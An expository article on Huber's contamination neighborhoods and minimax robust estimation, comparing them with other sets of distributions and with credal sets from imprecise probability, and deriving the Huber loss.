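# Huber's contamination neighborhoods and minimax robust statistics as forerunners of credal sets

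## Statistical models that are only roughly right

Robust statistics is the study of procedures that still work well when their assumptions are slightly wrong. The Swiss statistician Peter Huber gave the subject its first general theory in 1964. Statisticians at the time usually assumed a probability model for their data and looked for the procedure that was best if the model was true. Huber instead considered a set of models around the assumed one and looked for the procedure with the best worst-case performance over that set. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi and others used sets of probabilities to describe the beliefs of someone whose evidence does not single out one probability for each event. The two lines of work share much of their mathematics, though they began with different problems.

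### What a few bad observations do

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every range of values that an observation might take. For errors of measurement the usual choice is the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, whose width statisticians describe by its standard deviation or by the square of that number, the variance. Suppose an analyst measures a length many times and assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. This is the analyst's nominal model: the single distribution P that the analyst would assume if it were exactly right. In fact only 95% of the readings follow it. The other 5% come from a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because the instrument sometimes slips. The variance of a single reading is then

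0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 10² = 5.95

instead of 1. The average of n independent readings has a variance n times smaller than that of a single reading, so it rises in the same proportion, from 1/n to 5.95/n. The analyst needs almost six times as many readings to reach the precision that the nominal model promised.

The sample median, the middle reading when all are sorted by size, loses little precision. In large samples its variance is about 1/(4nf(0)²), where f(0) is the height of the distribution's curve at the centre. This is 1.57/n under the nominal model and 1.72/n with the 5% of bad readings. If the bad readings had a standard deviation of 100, the variance of the mean would rise to about 501/n, while the median's would stay below 1.75/n. The mean is therefore clearly better than the median if the nominal model is exactly right, but far worse if the model is wrong in this way.

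Statisticians and economists call a model misspecified when the true distribution is not among those it allows. Misspecification differs from ordinary uncertainty about which of several candidate models is true, because every candidate may be false. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) start from a decision maker who is unsure which model to use and regards all of them as simplifications.

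Frank Hampel, who with Huber built much of the early theory, argued that statistical models are normally misspecified. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, attributed this to rounding, to gross errors such as misplaced decimal points, and to many models being only approximations. A spot check of medical data in one clinic had found 8–12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. Hampel took 5–10% of wrong values to be the rule, and mentioned as an exception a set of some 3,000 observations in which an experienced statistician could find nothing wrong. A later survey, Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, gave 1–10% for routine scientific data. These figures rest only on scattered checks and the experience of individual statisticians, but they make the 5% in the example above look ordinary.

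Even with every blunder removed, the normal model would not fit exactly. In his 1973 survey, Hampel reported that large, carefully collected samples in astronomy and geodesy contained slightly but definitely more extreme errors than the normal distribution implies. The "normal law of error" ought to hold for such data if it holds for any.

### Why statisticians assumed normality

The normal distribution is widely accepted partly because it is convenient. According to Hampel, Carl Friedrich Gauss saw that the best way to combine measurements depends on the distribution of their errors, which nobody knew. Gauss therefore asked which error distribution would make the arithmetic mean, already the accepted method, the best one, and the answer was the normal distribution. Within a century almost everyone believed that errors were normally distributed, because mathematicians thought this was an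 empirical fact and users of statistics thought it was a theorem.

They had in mind the central limit theorem, which says roughly that a sum of many small independent influences, none of which dominates, has a distribution close to the normal. Huber remarked in 1964 that this can at most explain why many distributions in practice are approximately normal, and he stressed "approximately". Because the theorem describes a limit, it does not guarantee that the tails are close to normal in any particular set of data, and methods that square the errors are most sensitive to the tails. Many statisticians nevertheless hoped that a procedure that was best under exact normality would be nearly best under approximate normality.

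### Tukey's comparison of 1960

The statistician John Tukey showed that this hope was unfounded, using an old dispute over whether to measure the spread of observations by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, or by the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had recommended the mean absolute deviation in 1914. Ronald Fisher seemed to settle the matter in 1920 when he replied that for normal errors the standard deviation is more efficient, meaning that it reaches the same precision with fewer observations. The relative efficiency of the mean absolute deviation is 88%, so it needs 100 observations to match the precision of the standard deviation with 88.

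To see how the 88% would change, Tukey mixed a small share ε of observations from a second normal distribution, with the same centre and three times the standard deviation, into the first. The figure rises quickly. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, reports that Tukey put the share at which the ranking of the two measures reverses at 0.018, and that Huber later corrected this to 0.0018, or about two observations in a thousand.

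A short calculation shows why so few suffice. The two measures estimate different multiples of the spread, so a fair comparison divides the variance of each by the square of what it estimates. If the narrower distribution has standard deviation 1, the mixture has an average square of 1 + 8ε, an average fourth power of 3(1 + 80ε) and an average absolute value of √(2/π)(1 + 2ε). In large samples the efficiency of the mean absolute deviation relative to the standard deviation is then

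¼[3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1] ÷ [π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1].

The precision of the standard deviation depends on the fourth power of the errors, and tripling an error multiplies its fourth power by 81. That is the source of the 80 in the formula. The formula gives these values:

| Share ε of wider observations | Relative efficiency of the mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.0018 | 1.00 |
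| 0.01 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 2.03 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.02 |

At 5% contamination, well within Hampel's range, the standard deviation needs twice as many observations as the measure it was expected to outperform. Fisher's calculation was correct, but according to Huber's *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures* (2009), the mistake was to treat the standard model as exactly true.

Checking the data for normality first would not have prevented the trouble, because two observations in a thousand from a distribution only three times as wide leave almost no trace, and most of them fall among the ordinary readings. Tukey concluded in the 1960 paper that gross departures from normality will come to light, so the practical concern must be with departures that are barely detectable or undetectable, whose effects may be large. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*,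 regards this as Tukey's decisive contribution. Others had already used mixtures of normal distributions, and Eddington had noticed that the supposedly inferior measure could do better in practice. Tukey identified the general fault, which is that some classical procedures are excessively sensitive to deviations that look negligible.

A single large enough error can also ruin the mean absolute deviation, as Hampel pointed out. Tukey's result also covers only one kind of contamination, in which the bad observations are normal with three times the usual spread. An analyst who knew this could build them into the model, but usually the analyst knows only that some small share of the observations may be bad. A general theory therefore had to deal with many possible contaminants at once, and Huber's 1964 paper did so by allowing every mixture (1−ε)P + εH, where H is an unknown distribution. Hampel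 (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of an approximately valid model, a notion missing from Fisher's theory of exact models.

### Estimators, tests, losses and the worst case

When many distributions are possible, a procedure may perform well under some and badly under others, so the analyst needs a way to rank procedures. An estimator is a rule that turns the data into a guess at an unknown quantity. The mean and the median, for example, both estimate the centre of a distribution. A test is a rule that uses the data to decide between two hypotheses, and it can err by rejecting the first when it is true or by keeping it when the second is true. A loss is a number that expresses how bad an error is, such as the squared distance between the guess and the truth. Statisticians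 judge a procedure by its expected loss, the average over all the data sets that a given distribution could produce. Around 1950, Abraham Wald used expected loss to unite estimation and testing in what became statistical decision theory.

The expected loss depends on the distribution, and the analyst does not know which one is true. A minimax procedure is the one whose worst-case loss over the set of distributions is smallest. In the example of the repeated measurements, suppose that the only procedures on offer are the mean and the median and that the only possible distributions are the two already described. With squared error as the loss, multiplied by n, the large-sample figures are:

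| | All readings good | 5% of readings bad | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.72 | 1.72 |

The median is the minimax choice. It raises the variance by 57% if all the readings are good, but the variance never exceeds 1.72.

The table also contains a saddle point, which is a pair of a procedure and a distribution, each the best reply to the other. If 5% of the readings are bad, the analyst can do no better than the median. If the analyst uses the median, an opponent who chose the distribution in order to do harm could do no better than to make 5% of the readings bad. In symbols, write L(d, F) for the expected loss of procedure d when the distribution is F. The pair (d\*, F\*) is a saddle point if

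L(d\*, F) ≤ L(d\*, F\*) ≤ L(d, F\*)

for every distribution F in the set and every available procedure d. The left-hand inequality says that d\* never does worse than it does under F\*, and the right-hand one says that no procedure beats d\* under F\*. It follows that d\* is minimax, because any other procedure already loses at least as much under F\* alone. Statisticians call F\* the least favorable distribution. Its practical value is considerable. An analyst who can guess F\* has only to find the best procedure for that one distribution, which is a familiar kind of problem, and then check that the procedure does no worse anywhere else in the set. Huber's own estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median, came out of a pair of this kind.

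Some problems have a saddle point only if the analyst may choose at random and the set of distributions includes mixtures. Suppose the task is to guess whether an event will happen, a wrong guess has a loss of 1, and the set holds just two distributions, one that makes the event certain and one that makes it impossible. There is no saddle point, because each guess is wrong under one of the distributions, and the analyst would do better under that distribution by switching to the other guess. Now suppose the analyst may toss a fair coin to choose the guess, and the set also contains every mixture of the two distributions. The coin toss has an expected loss of ½ under every distribution in the enlarged set, and every way of guessing has an expected loss of ½ under the distribution that gives the event a probability of ½. The coin toss and that distribution therefore form a saddle point. A set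 is convex if it contains all the mixtures of its members, and many results about minimax procedures assume convexity for this reason.

### Sets of probabilities as beliefs

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents uncertain belief ("closed" means that the set includes its boundary). The term comes from Levi, who held that a person may see clearly that the evidence does not justify any exact probability, and should then keep all the distributions that the evidence leaves open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in the *Historical appendix* to its article on the subject. The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory at length in a 1991 book that made "imprecise probability" the common name of the field. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is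 the largest. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is ⅓ under every member of the set, so its lower and upper probabilities are both ⅓. Blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of ⅔.

Huber's set of mixtures fits this definition in many standard settings. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, treat the contamination model as a credal set and note that the worst-case expected loss of a decision over such a set equals what Walley's school calls the upper expectation of the loss. The influence has run mainly from robust statistics to imprecise probability. According to *Frequentist statistics with imprecise probabilities*, part of the handbook *Introduction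 to Imprecise Probabilities*, the available frequentist methods that use imprecise probabilities have come almost exclusively from robust statistics.

Robust statisticians used a set of models because they could not assume that any particular one was exactly right. Agents that hold sets of probabilities can be described with the same mathematics, but that alone does not show what the statisticians' experience implies for them, because the sets have different meanings. Huber's set contains distributions that might be generating the data, and one of them is. Levi's set describes a state of mind and need not have a correct member. The tasks also differ. In the classical theory, the statistician chooses one procedure before seeing the data and applies it once. An agent has to revise its beliefs as evidence arrives and act on them repeatedly.

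Sets of probabilities may also not deliver the robustness that people expect of them. Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, observed that greater robustness seems to be the main argument for preferring imprecise probability to Bayesian statistics, in which a single distribution represents belief. The objection in Cattaneo's conference slides (2013) is that replacing an exact probability with an interval requires choosing two exact numbers, the lower and the upper one, and the conclusions may be sensitive to them. Robust statisticians face a similar difficulty with the contamination level ε, the weight they give to the unknown distribution. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies ranges that should contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability even when some of the data are bad. Such a range follows directly from a robust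 estimator's error bound if the analyst knows ε, but otherwise the bound does not yield a valid range by itself, because it depends on ε.

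## Contamination neighborhoods and the other sets drawn around a model

Huber's 1964 set contains every distribution of the form

Q = (1−ε)P + εH,

where the analyst fixes the nominal model P and the contamination level ε in advance, and H is any distribution at all. This set is the contamination neighborhood of P. An observation comes from P with probability 1−ε and from H with probability ε.

### Bounds on probabilities and expected values

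Let f be a payoff that depends on the outcome. Its expected value under the mixture is

E_Q[f] = (1−ε)E_P[f] + εE_H[f],

and only the last term depends on H. That term is smallest when H puts all its weight on the outcome with the lowest payoff. If no payoff is the lowest, H can still come as close as one likes to the greatest lower bound, written inf f. The lower expectation over the neighborhood is therefore

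(1−ε)E_P[f] + ε·inf f.

The probability of an event A is the expected value of a payoff of 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not, so the same argument gives bounds on probabilities. Unless A is certain or impossible by definition, H(A) can be any value from 0 to 1, so the lower probability of A is (1−ε)P(A) and the upper probability is (1−ε)P(A) + ε. With P(A) = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, these are 0.27 and 0.37. A bet that pays 10 if A happens and loses 2 otherwise then has an expected value of 1.6 under the nominal model and a lower expectation of 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.24.

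The set is convex. If two members have contaminants H₁ and H₂, a mixture of them with weights λ and 1−λ is

(1−ε)P + ε[λH₁ + (1−λ)H₂],

which has the same form, because the expression in brackets is again a distribution. With finitely many outcomes the set is also closed, and so it is a credal set. Walley's school calls it the linear-vacuous mixture. "Linear" refers to the ordinary expectation under P, and "vacuous" to the set of all distributions, which represents complete ignorance. Destercke and Dubois, in *Special Cases*, list it among the standard neighborhood models of imprecise probability. With finitely many outcomes, bounds on the single outcomes are enough to determine the whole set, as Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, points out, and its upper probability is two-alternating, a property that matters for tests.

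A distribution Q belongs to the neighborhood exactly when Q(A) ≥ (1−ε)P(A) for every event A. The remainder, (Q − (1−ε)P)/ε, is then a distribution and can serve as H. An event can lose at most a share ε of its nominal probability, but it can gain a much larger share. In the example, the probability of A can fall by 0.03 or rise by 0.07, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand under P can rise to about one in ten.

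### Which errors each set admits

A contamination neighborhood suits data in which most observations follow the model and a few are badly wrong. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, cite noise bursts in radio systems, movement artifacts in biomedical recordings and defective sensors as examples. They consider the neighborhood too pessimistic where gross errors are easy to recognize, as in a count of the defective items in a lot, and too optimistic where every observation departs moderately from the model.

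A contamination neighborhood with ε = 0.05 allows the probability of any event to fall by at most a twentieth of its nominal value, so it excludes some small errors in the model. Suppose that the nominal model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and that an instrument adds 0.1 to every reading. The probability of a reading below −1 falls from 15.9% to 13.6%, a loss of about a seventh, so the neighborhood does not contain the shifted distribution. Smaller shifts exceed the limit only further out in the tail, where this matters less in practice. The neighborhood does contain normal distributions that are slightly too wide, with a standard deviation of up to 1/(1−ε), but none that are too narrow. It also excludes rounding, which Hampel listed among the ordinary causes of misspecification. If readings are rounded to the nearest tenth, the probability of a reading that is not a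 multiple of 0.1 falls from 1 to 0.

The total variation ball contains every Q that differs from P by at most ε on every event. For P(A) = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the interval is [0.2, 0.4]. The ball is larger than the contamination neighborhood, though some writers treat the two as the same. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), for example, describe Huber's contamination sets in terms of total variation distance in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*. Chen and colleagues explain the difference in terms of adding and deleting observations. Contamination adds a share ε of arbitrary observations to the model. Trimming, the opposite operation, deletes up to a share ε of the model's own observations and rescales the rest, which gives the interval [0.22, 0.33] in the example. The total variation ball allows both at once. An event with a nominal probability of 0.05 can therefore become impossible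 in a ball of radius 0.1, while contamination at that level leaves it a probability of at least 0.045.

Bookmakers arrived at the trimming set independently, through the pari-mutuel model from horse betting. In this model, the upper probability of A is (1+δ)P(A), capped at 1, where δ is the bookmaker's margin. Setting δ = ε/(1−ε) reproduces the trimming bounds. For contamination, trimming and total variation, the lower probability is a straight-line function of P(A), cut off at zero where necessary. *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) uses this shape to define a wider family, the vertical barrier models, which includes the pari-mutuel and contamination models.

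For statisticians, contamination and total variation neighborhoods differ largely in scale. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) compared how many observations a test needs to tell two hypotheses apart under each kind of neighborhood. Up to constant factors, a test under total variation at level ε needs at least as many observations as one under contamination at level ε, and at most as many as one under contamination at level 2ε.

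A density band contains the distributions whose density stays between a lower and an upper limit at every point. *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities* extended Huber's results on tests to such sets. Fauß and colleagues show that a band is a contamination neighborhood with a restricted H. If the limits are 0.75 and 1.2 times the nominal density, then ε is 0.25, and the density of H can be at most (1.2 − 0.75)/0.25 = 1.8 times the nominal one. Such a band allows moderate errors everywhere but excludes gross errors, because 1.8 times the nominal density is still close to zero far from the centre. An analyst who understands the data can make the band wide in some regions and narrow in others, though Fauß and colleagues note that the limits of a band are harder to estimate from data than a single radius.

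An f-divergence ball contains the distributions for which the average of f(q(x)/p(x)) under P is at most some radius, where p and q are the densities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation is one case, and the best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, with f(t) = t log t. A Kullback–Leibler ball suits models that are slightly wrong everywhere, since shifting every reading by s standard deviations gives a divergence of only s²/2. Gross errors give much larger divergences. In the earlier example of repeated measurements, 5% of the readings came from a normal distribution ten times as wide, and the mixture's divergence from the nominal model is about 2.2. A ball large enough to contain that mixture would also contain a shift of every reading by 2.1 standard deviations, which would make the nominal model almost useless.

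None of the sets so far depends on how far apart two outcomes are. If the nominal model is the list of values seen in a small sample, a Kullback–Leibler ball excludes every distribution that gives probability to a value not yet seen, and a contamination neighborhood treats unseen values the same whether they are close to the observed ones or far from them. Xie and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Shifting every reading by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, and rounding to the nearest tenth gives at most 0.05. Moving 1% of the readings by 100 gives a distance of 1, so a ball of modest radius allows frequent gross errors only if they are small.

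The Kolmogorov distance between two distributions is the largest difference, over all points x, between their probabilities of an outcome no greater than x. Huber used it in 1964 to define an alternative neighborhood of the normal distribution. According to *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972), his solution covered radii up to about 0.03, and the note extended it to larger ones. The table shows which errors each set contains when the nominal model is normal with standard deviation 1. The radius is 0.1 for the Wasserstein ball and 0.05 for the other balls, and ε is 0.05.

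| Set | 5% of readings arbitrarily far out | Every reading shifted by 0.1 | Every reading rounded to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | yes | no | no |
| Total variation | yes | yes | no |
| Density band (0.75 to 1.2 times nominal) | no | no | no |
| Kullback–Leibler | no | yes | no |
| Wasserstein | no | yes | yes |
| Kolmogorov | yes | yes | yes |

The Kolmogorov ball contains all three errors, but it needs outcomes with a natural order, and a larger set also has a worse worst case. Fauß and colleagues describe the choice of set as a compromise, because a set that is too small leaves out errors that occur and one that is too large produces procedures that work badly under ordinary conditions.

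### Contaminated observations or a doubted model

The formula (1−ε)P + εH describes a single draw. When there are many observations, ε can mean two things. On the per-observation reading, each observation independently has probability ε of coming from H. With ε = 0.05 and 100 observations, five come from H on average, and the probability that none do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On the whole-model reading, P describes the entire sequence of observations, and ε is the probability that the entire sequence comes from H instead. With the same numbers, there is a 95% probability that all 100 observations come from P, and a 5% probability that the whole data set comes from H and may be arbitrary.

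Huber used the per-observation reading. In *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), he aimed to ensure that a small minority of observations never overrides the majority, which presupposes that most observations are good. In the 1964 theory, the observations are independent and all have the same contaminated distribution. Fauß and colleagues allow a different H for each observation, and even dependence between observations, as long as the distribution of each one given the others stays in the set. In a harsher version, an adversary sees the complete data set before deciding what to corrupt. Vallinayagam and colleagues found that a test against this adversary needs only about as many observations as a test against an ordinary contaminant with a slightly larger ε.

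The whole-model reading is more natural for a state of belief. An agent may have one detailed account of how the world works and think it 95% likely to be right, with no idea what to expect if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a similar interpretation from the imprecise-probability literature, in which ε is the probability that a source of information is unreliable. Theorists in that field call this adjustment for unreliability "discounting" and apply it to sets of distributions as well as single ones.

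An agent could also hold a per-observation belief, for instance about a thermometer that fails now and then. This produces a different set of beliefs about the whole sequence. Each member gives the nominal model of the sequence a weight of (1−ε)ⁿ, where n is the number of observations, so the weight on contamination somewhere in the sequence approaches 1 as n grows. If the observations must also be independent, the set is not convex, because a mixture of two models with independent observations usually does not keep them independent. The two readings also lead to different results when the agent updates on evidence.

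### Acts with the same worst payoff

Suppose an agent ranks its possible acts by their lower expectations over a contamination neighborhood. For two acts with payoffs f and g, the difference is

(1−ε)(E_P[f] − E_P[g]) + ε(inf f − inf g).

If both acts have the same worst payoff, the second term vanishes and the sign depends only on the nominal expectations. So when all available acts have the same worst payoff, contamination doesn't change their ranking for any ε below 1. For example, an agent that allows a 40% chance of being completely wrong (ε = 0.4) makes the same choice as it would with ε = 0.

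When two acts have different worst payoffs, their ranking can depend on ε. Suppose f has an expected payoff of 10 and a worst payoff of −100, while g has an expected payoff of 8 and a worst payoff of −20. Choosing g lowers the expected payoff by 2 but raises the worst payoff by 80, so the agent prefers g once ε exceeds 2/82, or about 2.4%. This holds however probable the worst outcomes are under P, even if their probability is zero. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which outcomes the agent counts as possible. If it adds a catastrophe that could follow any act and is equally bad in every case, the worst payoffs become equal and ε no longer affects the ranking.

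The rule does not hold for total variation, because that ball also allows good outcomes to be deleted. Suppose one act pays 100 with probability 0.1 and another pays 9 with probability 0.9, and each pays nothing otherwise. With ε = 0.1, their lower expectations over the contamination neighborhood are 9 and 7.29, so the first act ranks higher, as it does under P. Over the total variation ball of radius 0.1, the probability of the large prize can fall to zero, so the lower expectations are 0 and 7.2 and the second act ranks higher. Contamination is therefore a poor safeguard for an agent mainly worried that its model exaggerates the chance of a rare success.

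The same rule shows how much robust estimation depends on the per-observation interpretation. In the example of repeated measurements, let the loss be 1 if the estimate misses the true length by more than some tolerance and 0 otherwise. Under the whole-model interpretation, H can put every measurement in the wrong place, so the mean and the median both miss. They have the same worst loss, so contamination does not affect their ranking, and the mean remains the better choice for normal errors. The median has an advantage only when the contaminant spoils a minority of the measurements.

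### Losses without a bound

The lower expectation contains the term ε·inf f, which is minus infinity when the payoff f has no lower bound. For example, a shopkeeper must order stock before knowing the demand and loses money on every unit of demand the shop cannot meet. If demand has no upper limit, H can be concentrated on arbitrarily large demands, and the lower expectation is minus infinity for every possible order and every ε above zero. The shopkeeper therefore cannot use it to choose between orders. A statistician can limit the effect of a few bad readings by using an estimator such as the median, but the shopkeeper has no similar way to limit demand.

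Every set that includes the contamination neighborhood, such as the total variation ball, has the same defect. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work avoided it by assuming that outcomes are bounded or by restricting the kinds of loss. Their 2026 method uses the data to find a region that contains most of the probability, which they call the bulk, and contaminates the model only inside that region. They call the resulting sets bulk-calibrated credal sets.

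The construction splits the data in two. The analyst uses the first part to choose the region's shape, for example an ellipsoid around the average, and to give every possible outcome a score that increases with its distance from the centre. The second part, with m observations, determines the region's size. The analyst chooses the smallest region that contains at least a share 1−γ of these observations plus a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). A standard inequality then guarantees, with confidence 1−δ, that the region holds at least 1−γ of the distribution that produced the data. For γ = δ = 0.05, this takes at least 738 observations in the second part.

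The nominal model, restricted to the bulk and rescaled, then takes the place of P, and H can be any distribution inside the bulk. The worst-case expected loss is

(1−ε) × (expected loss in the bulk) + ε × (largest loss in the bulk),

which is finite for the losses in common use. For many of them the largest loss over an ellipsoid or a box has an explicit formula, so standard optimization software can find the best decision.

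Chen and colleagues bound the loss outside the bulk separately, by assuming that some power of the loss higher than the first has a finite average in the new environment, where the decision will apply. If the squared loss has a finite average, the region outside the bulk contributes to the average loss at most the root-mean-square loss times the square root of the probability outside the bulk. With 5% outside, that is 0.22 times the root-mean-square loss. The assumption rules out some contaminants, so H is no longer completely arbitrary. The bound also depends on quantities that the analyst cannot learn from the original data, including the true contamination level, so computing it requires data from the new environment.

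The method nevertheless performed well in three experiments. The simulated one was a stock-ordering problem with five products and heavy-tailed demand, in which 0%, 10% or 20% of the test cases were sudden surges. The bulk-calibrated sets gave the best trade-off between average cost and its variance when there were surges. When there were none, a large ε made the orders too cautious, but the best ε did about as well as the best rival methods. A calculation took 1.3 seconds, compared with 23.5 seconds for a Wasserstein method designed to resist outliers.

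In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues fitted a model of house prices in the eastern half of California and applied it to the westernmost fifth of the data. The average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for the best rival, a Wasserstein method. The third experiment classified online comments with a simple linear model and measured accuracy separately in 16 groups. Ordinary training was 89% accurate overall but only 2% accurate in its worst group. A version of the new method that also guarded against changes in the mix of groups reached 83% overall and 52% in the worst group, which is barely better than chance with two classes. The best existing method reached 46% in the worst group.

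Only the stock-ordering experiment tested contamination in Huber's sense. In the housing experiment, the whole relation between features and prices may differ between coastal and eastern houses, rather than only in a small share of arbitrary exceptions. The gain in the housing experiment is evidence that the worst-case term is useful in practice, but it does not confirm the model of error from which Chen and colleagues derived the term.

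### Choosing the contamination level

Robust statisticians can take ε from experience with similar data, as Hampel did with the figure of 1–10% gross errors. The data at hand can show that ε is too small, but never that it is too large. This is because any distribution in the neighborhood for one value of ε is also in the neighborhood for every larger value, since part of P can always count as part of H.

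Even that check is unavailable when the concern is a future environment. Chen and colleagues point out that clean training data contain no information about future contamination, and they treat ε as a budget for robustness. For the house prices, they chose ε by repeatedly holding back one geographic block of the eastern data and testing on it. This works to the extent that differences within the east resemble the difference between east and west.

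A rough guess of ε may not be good enough. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed pairs of hypotheses over only three possible outcomes for which a very slight overestimate of ε greatly increases the number of observations a test needs. For other pairs, a slight underestimate makes the sum of the test's two error probabilities approach 1, the value for guessing. They chose these cases to be extreme. They also proved that changes in ε of the order of ε² alter the required number of observations by no more than a constant factor, and that contamination has little effect if it is small enough relative to the distance between the hypotheses.

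These results strengthen Cattaneo's objection that an interval of probabilities requires exact choices of its own. Choosing ε is even harder on the whole-model reading, because ε is then not a countable share of bad observations. An agent might ask how often comparable models have failed, but it would first have to decide which models are comparable and what counts as failure.

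## Estimating a location when some of the data are bad

In his 1964 paper, Huber applied the contamination neighborhood to the problem of estimating an unknown centre θ from independent readings x₁, …, xₙ scattered around it. Under the nominal model, the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Huber found the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, assuming the contaminant H is symmetric.

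### M-estimators and their variance

The mean of the readings is the number T that makes the sum of squared differences Σ(xᵢ − T)² as small as possible, and the median does the same for the sum of absolute differences Σ|xᵢ − T|. Huber considered all estimators of this form, in which T minimizes

Σρ(xᵢ − T)

for some function ρ, and called them M-estimators. They include every maximum likelihood estimator, which picks the centre that makes the observed data most probable. If the errors have density f, its ρ is −log f.

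If ρ has a derivative ψ, then T solves Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0. A reading at distance x from the estimate pulls on it with strength ψ(x). For the mean, the pull is proportional to the distance, so one extreme reading can outweigh all the others. For the median, the pull is +1 or −1 at any distance.

In large samples the error of an M-estimator is approximately normal with variance V(ψ, F)/n, where F is the true distribution of the errors and

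V(ψ, F) = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])².

The numerator is the average squared pull of a reading. The denominator reflects how quickly the pulls come back into balance when T moves. For the mean, V is the variance of F, which contamination can make arbitrarily large. Huber judged an estimator by its largest V over the neighborhood. He did not use the exact variance at a given sample size because there is always a tiny probability that every reading comes from H, which makes the worst exact variance infinite for any estimator that stays within the range of the data, including the median.

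If H is symmetric around the true centre, as the symmetry condition requires, an M-estimator with a symmetric ρ is right on average, so only its variance matters.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a single reading reveals about the centre. For errors with density f it is

I(F) = ∫ (f′(x)/f(x))² f(x) dx.

The ratio f′/f is the relative change in the density when the centre moves slightly. A small shift is easier to detect where the density is steep, because it changes the probabilities more there than where the density is flat. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has Fisher information 1/σ², so doubling σ cuts the information in each reading to a quarter.

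Every M-estimator has V ≥ 1/I(F). Integration by parts shows that E[ψ′] equals the expected value of ψ·(−f′/f), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (E[ψ′])² ≤ E[ψ²]·I(F), which rearranges to the bound. Equality holds when ψ is proportional to −f′/f, as it is for the maximum likelihood estimator.

An opponent who had to choose F before the statistician chose ψ would therefore pick the distribution with the least Fisher information. Huber proved that for a convex set of distributions, it does not matter who chooses first. If F₀ is the member with the least Fisher information, then F₀ and its maximum likelihood estimator form a saddle point, and the worst-case variance is 1/I(F₀). *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015) explains that this replaces a hard joint search over estimators and distributions with a search for one distribution.

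### The least favorable density

To find F₀ for the contamination neighborhood, write its density as f = u². The Fisher information becomes 4∫(u′)² dx, and the task is to make this as small as possible while f integrates to 1 and stays at or above (1−ε)φ, where φ is the standard normal density. Wherever the contaminant adds nothing, f equals (1−ε)φ. Wherever it adds something, the calculus of variations requires u″ to be a constant multiple of u, and the solution that dies away at infinity is an exponential. The two pieces must also join without a kink. At the joining point k, the normal curve has −f′/f = k, so the exponential must fall at rate k:

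f₀(x) = (1−ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,

f₀(x) = (1−ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x|−k)) for |x| > k.

The total probability fixes k. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal reading falls below x, the middle piece contributes (1−ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)) and the two tails contribute (1−ε)·2φ(k)/k. Their sum is 1 exactly when

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1−ε).

Taking −log f₀ and dropping a constant gives the matching loss, now known as the Huber loss:

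ρ(x) = x²/2 for |x| ≤ k,

ρ(x) = k|x| − k²/2 for |x| > k.

Huber's loss function is quadratic for errors up to size k, like the loss for the mean, and linear for larger errors, like the loss for the median. An observation with error x therefore pulls on the estimate with strength ψ(x), which equals x between −k and k, stays at −k below that range, and stays at k above it.

No symmetric contaminant harms this estimator more than the one in F₀. A contaminated reading adds most to E[ψ²] when its squared pull is at the maximum, k², and least to E[ψ′] where ψ is flat. Both conditions hold whenever H lies entirely outside the interval from −k to k, as in F₀.

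For the readings 9.2, 9.8, 10.1, 10.7 and 20, the mean is 11.96 and the median is 10.1. With k = 1.4, Huber's estimate is 10.3, the value from which the deviations sum to zero when each is capped at 1.4 in size. The first four deviations sum to −1.4, and the fifth, 9.7, is capped at +1.4. The estimate would be the same if the fifth reading were 2,000.

### Why the tails are not heavier

Huber wrote in 1964 that he had expected the least favorable distribution, F₀, to have much heavier tails. Its tails are exponential, so they are heavier than normal ones but rarely produce extreme outliers. With ε = 0.05, about 62% of the bad readings under F₀ lie within three standard deviations of the centre, where good readings also occur, and fewer than 3% lie beyond five.

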